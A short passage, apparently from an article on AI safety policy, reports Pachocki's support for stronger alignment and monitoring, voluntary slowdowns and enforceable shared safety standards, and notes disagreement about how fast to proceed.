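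Pachocki wants to strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI advances and to coordinate slowdowns where necessary. He does not think any company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. There are no reliable estimates of $a$ or $b$, so people who agree that generalisation is important can still reasonably disagree about how fast to proceed.
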